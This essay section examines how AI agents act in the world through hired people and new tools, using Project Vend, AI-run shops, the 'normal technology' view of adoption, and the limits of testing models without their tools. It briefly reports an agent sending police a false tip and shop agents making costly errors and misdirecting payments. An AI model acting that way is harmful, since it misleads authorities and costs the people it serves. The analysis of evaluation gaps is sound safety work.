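When an agent has no tool for a step, it may be able to pay or persuade someone to do it. The best-documented example is Project Vend, the shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in spring 2025, when the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, and staff at Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

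This solved the physical problem, but the shop still lost money, mostly because Claude made bad decisions. It turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Anthropic thought better instructions and easier-to-use business tools would have prevented many of these mistakes.

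Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports on a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop. The model could track customers and orders, compare suppliers in a browser, collect payment before ordering, and see what the shop had paid for each item. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

The model, the tools and the instructions all changed, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Anthropic gives a good deal of credit to a new requirement that Claude check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers had also begun to tire of pushing for discounts.

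Claude still needed people to run the shop. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that a person would check every purchase, and people delivered goods and filled the shelves. The chance of finishing without a person, which is the formula's strict test, was therefore 0 in both phases. That test is too strict for many purposes, because a human manager who never stocks a shelf is still running the shop.

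The second phase also gives an example of shared errors. Anthropic added a chief executive, a second agent on the same underlying model, partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree before another employee pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. Anthropic concluded that the chief executive had many of the shopkeeper's blind spots.

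In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses to run. It signed the lease on a café in Stockholm and gave an agent named Mona a budget and authority over operations (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). In San Francisco, an agent named Luna, based on Claude, managed a shop with human employees. In August, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Claude had fired a worker it managed.

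A worker at a San Francisco store managed by Luna, an AI agent, had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The headlines therefore credit Luna with a dismissal that it only recommended. The recommendation still mattered, because a reviewer who sees 17 late arrivals will probably agree with it.

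An agent that can send money and messages can therefore get some physical tasks done without actuators of its own. Someone has to agree to do the work, as the staff of Andon Labs had, and a step such as signing a lease may require a legally recognised person or company. Hiring also replaces the agent's own chance of success on a step with the chance that a stranger understands the request, accepts it and does it properly. If a courier did one of the five steps and got it right 90% of the time, *P* would be 0.73 instead of 0.77.

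### Why a callable action may change little

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect all this to take effect slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption usually takes much longer because it depends on people and organisations changing how they work.

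The main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. By this reasoning, a company that gives an agent access to its invoices would gain little until it also reorganised its work.

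Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After failures like that, hospitals and regulators have good reason to demand evidence, and a faster model doesn't shorten the time needed to gather it. Researchers running a drug trial have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, and developers of self-driving cars have to accumulate miles on real roads without killing people.

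In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that competition will push companies into giving AI systems unchecked control, because an agent that makes expensive mistakes is a bad investment. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which society can restrict through permissions, audits and the law even as models become more intelligent. On this view, an action can be callable for years before it has much effect on anyone.

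Much of the recent evidence supports them. Few people bought anything through Instant Checkout, and today's robots can rarely compete with people on cost. GPT-5 needed a laboratory with skilled staff to find its cheaper protein recipe, and models gave beginners little measurable help with laboratory work.

Their argument is weaker for accidents and misuse. A useful refund requires five correct steps and an owner willing to rely on the agent, but a single wrong payment may be enough to cause harm. An institution's slowness also protects it only from actions that need its agreement. Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a form that was already open to the public, so the police didn't have to adopt anything first. Some bank customers gave agents their passwords while the banks were trying to keep agents out.

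Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary defences contained the damage in the two best-known cases, roughly as they would predict. A spam filter caught the false tip, and PocketOS got its database back. But these are only a few cases, from a period when most companies still tightly restricted their agents, and people whose wallets or databases had no backup fared worse.

### Testing a model without its tools

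With callable actions, a model that could only explain how to book a flight, rent a server or order a protein can now often do it, if it has a credential and someone to pay. Models still can't carry out everything they can explain, as the laboratory beginners and the robot tests that left dishes unwashed show, but each new tool for a missing step lets them do more.

A different gap may be growing between what a test of the bare model measures and what the deployed agent can cause. The refund agent's model would score 95% on a written test of each step both before and after the owner upgrades the key. But the upgrade raises the agent's chance of completing a refund from 0 to 0.77, and its chance of sending money to the wrong person also rises from zero.

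Many evaluators address this by testing agents with tools, but developers keep releasing new tools after the tests, and often these developers have no connection with the model's maker. Realistic tests also carry risks. After incidents such as the false tip, Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations, which makes them less like the conditions in which customers use the same models.

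Tests can miss rare errors, as the early stages of Nolla's pilot did, and these errors add up at scale. Even after 1,000 independent trials without a serious error, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 serious errors a day across a million daily actions. Trials of a single agent also reveal little about what happens when thousands act together. Stein says agents could all withdraw their users' money from a bank at the same moment, though he considers such risks mostly theoretical so far.

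A test without tools can also overestimate what an agent will do, so its result is neither a safe minimum nor a safe maximum. High scores on written virology questions made models look more useful to beginners than they later proved to be in the laboratory trial. An evaluator who had seen only Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results with mouse and keyboard would have overestimated how well it did when it also had tools.

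Whether this gap widens depends partly on what the model's developer and its customers know. The developer has the model's test results but may never learn which tools and keys a customer has connected. The studio's owner knows which key she gave the agent, but she has probably never read the test results.
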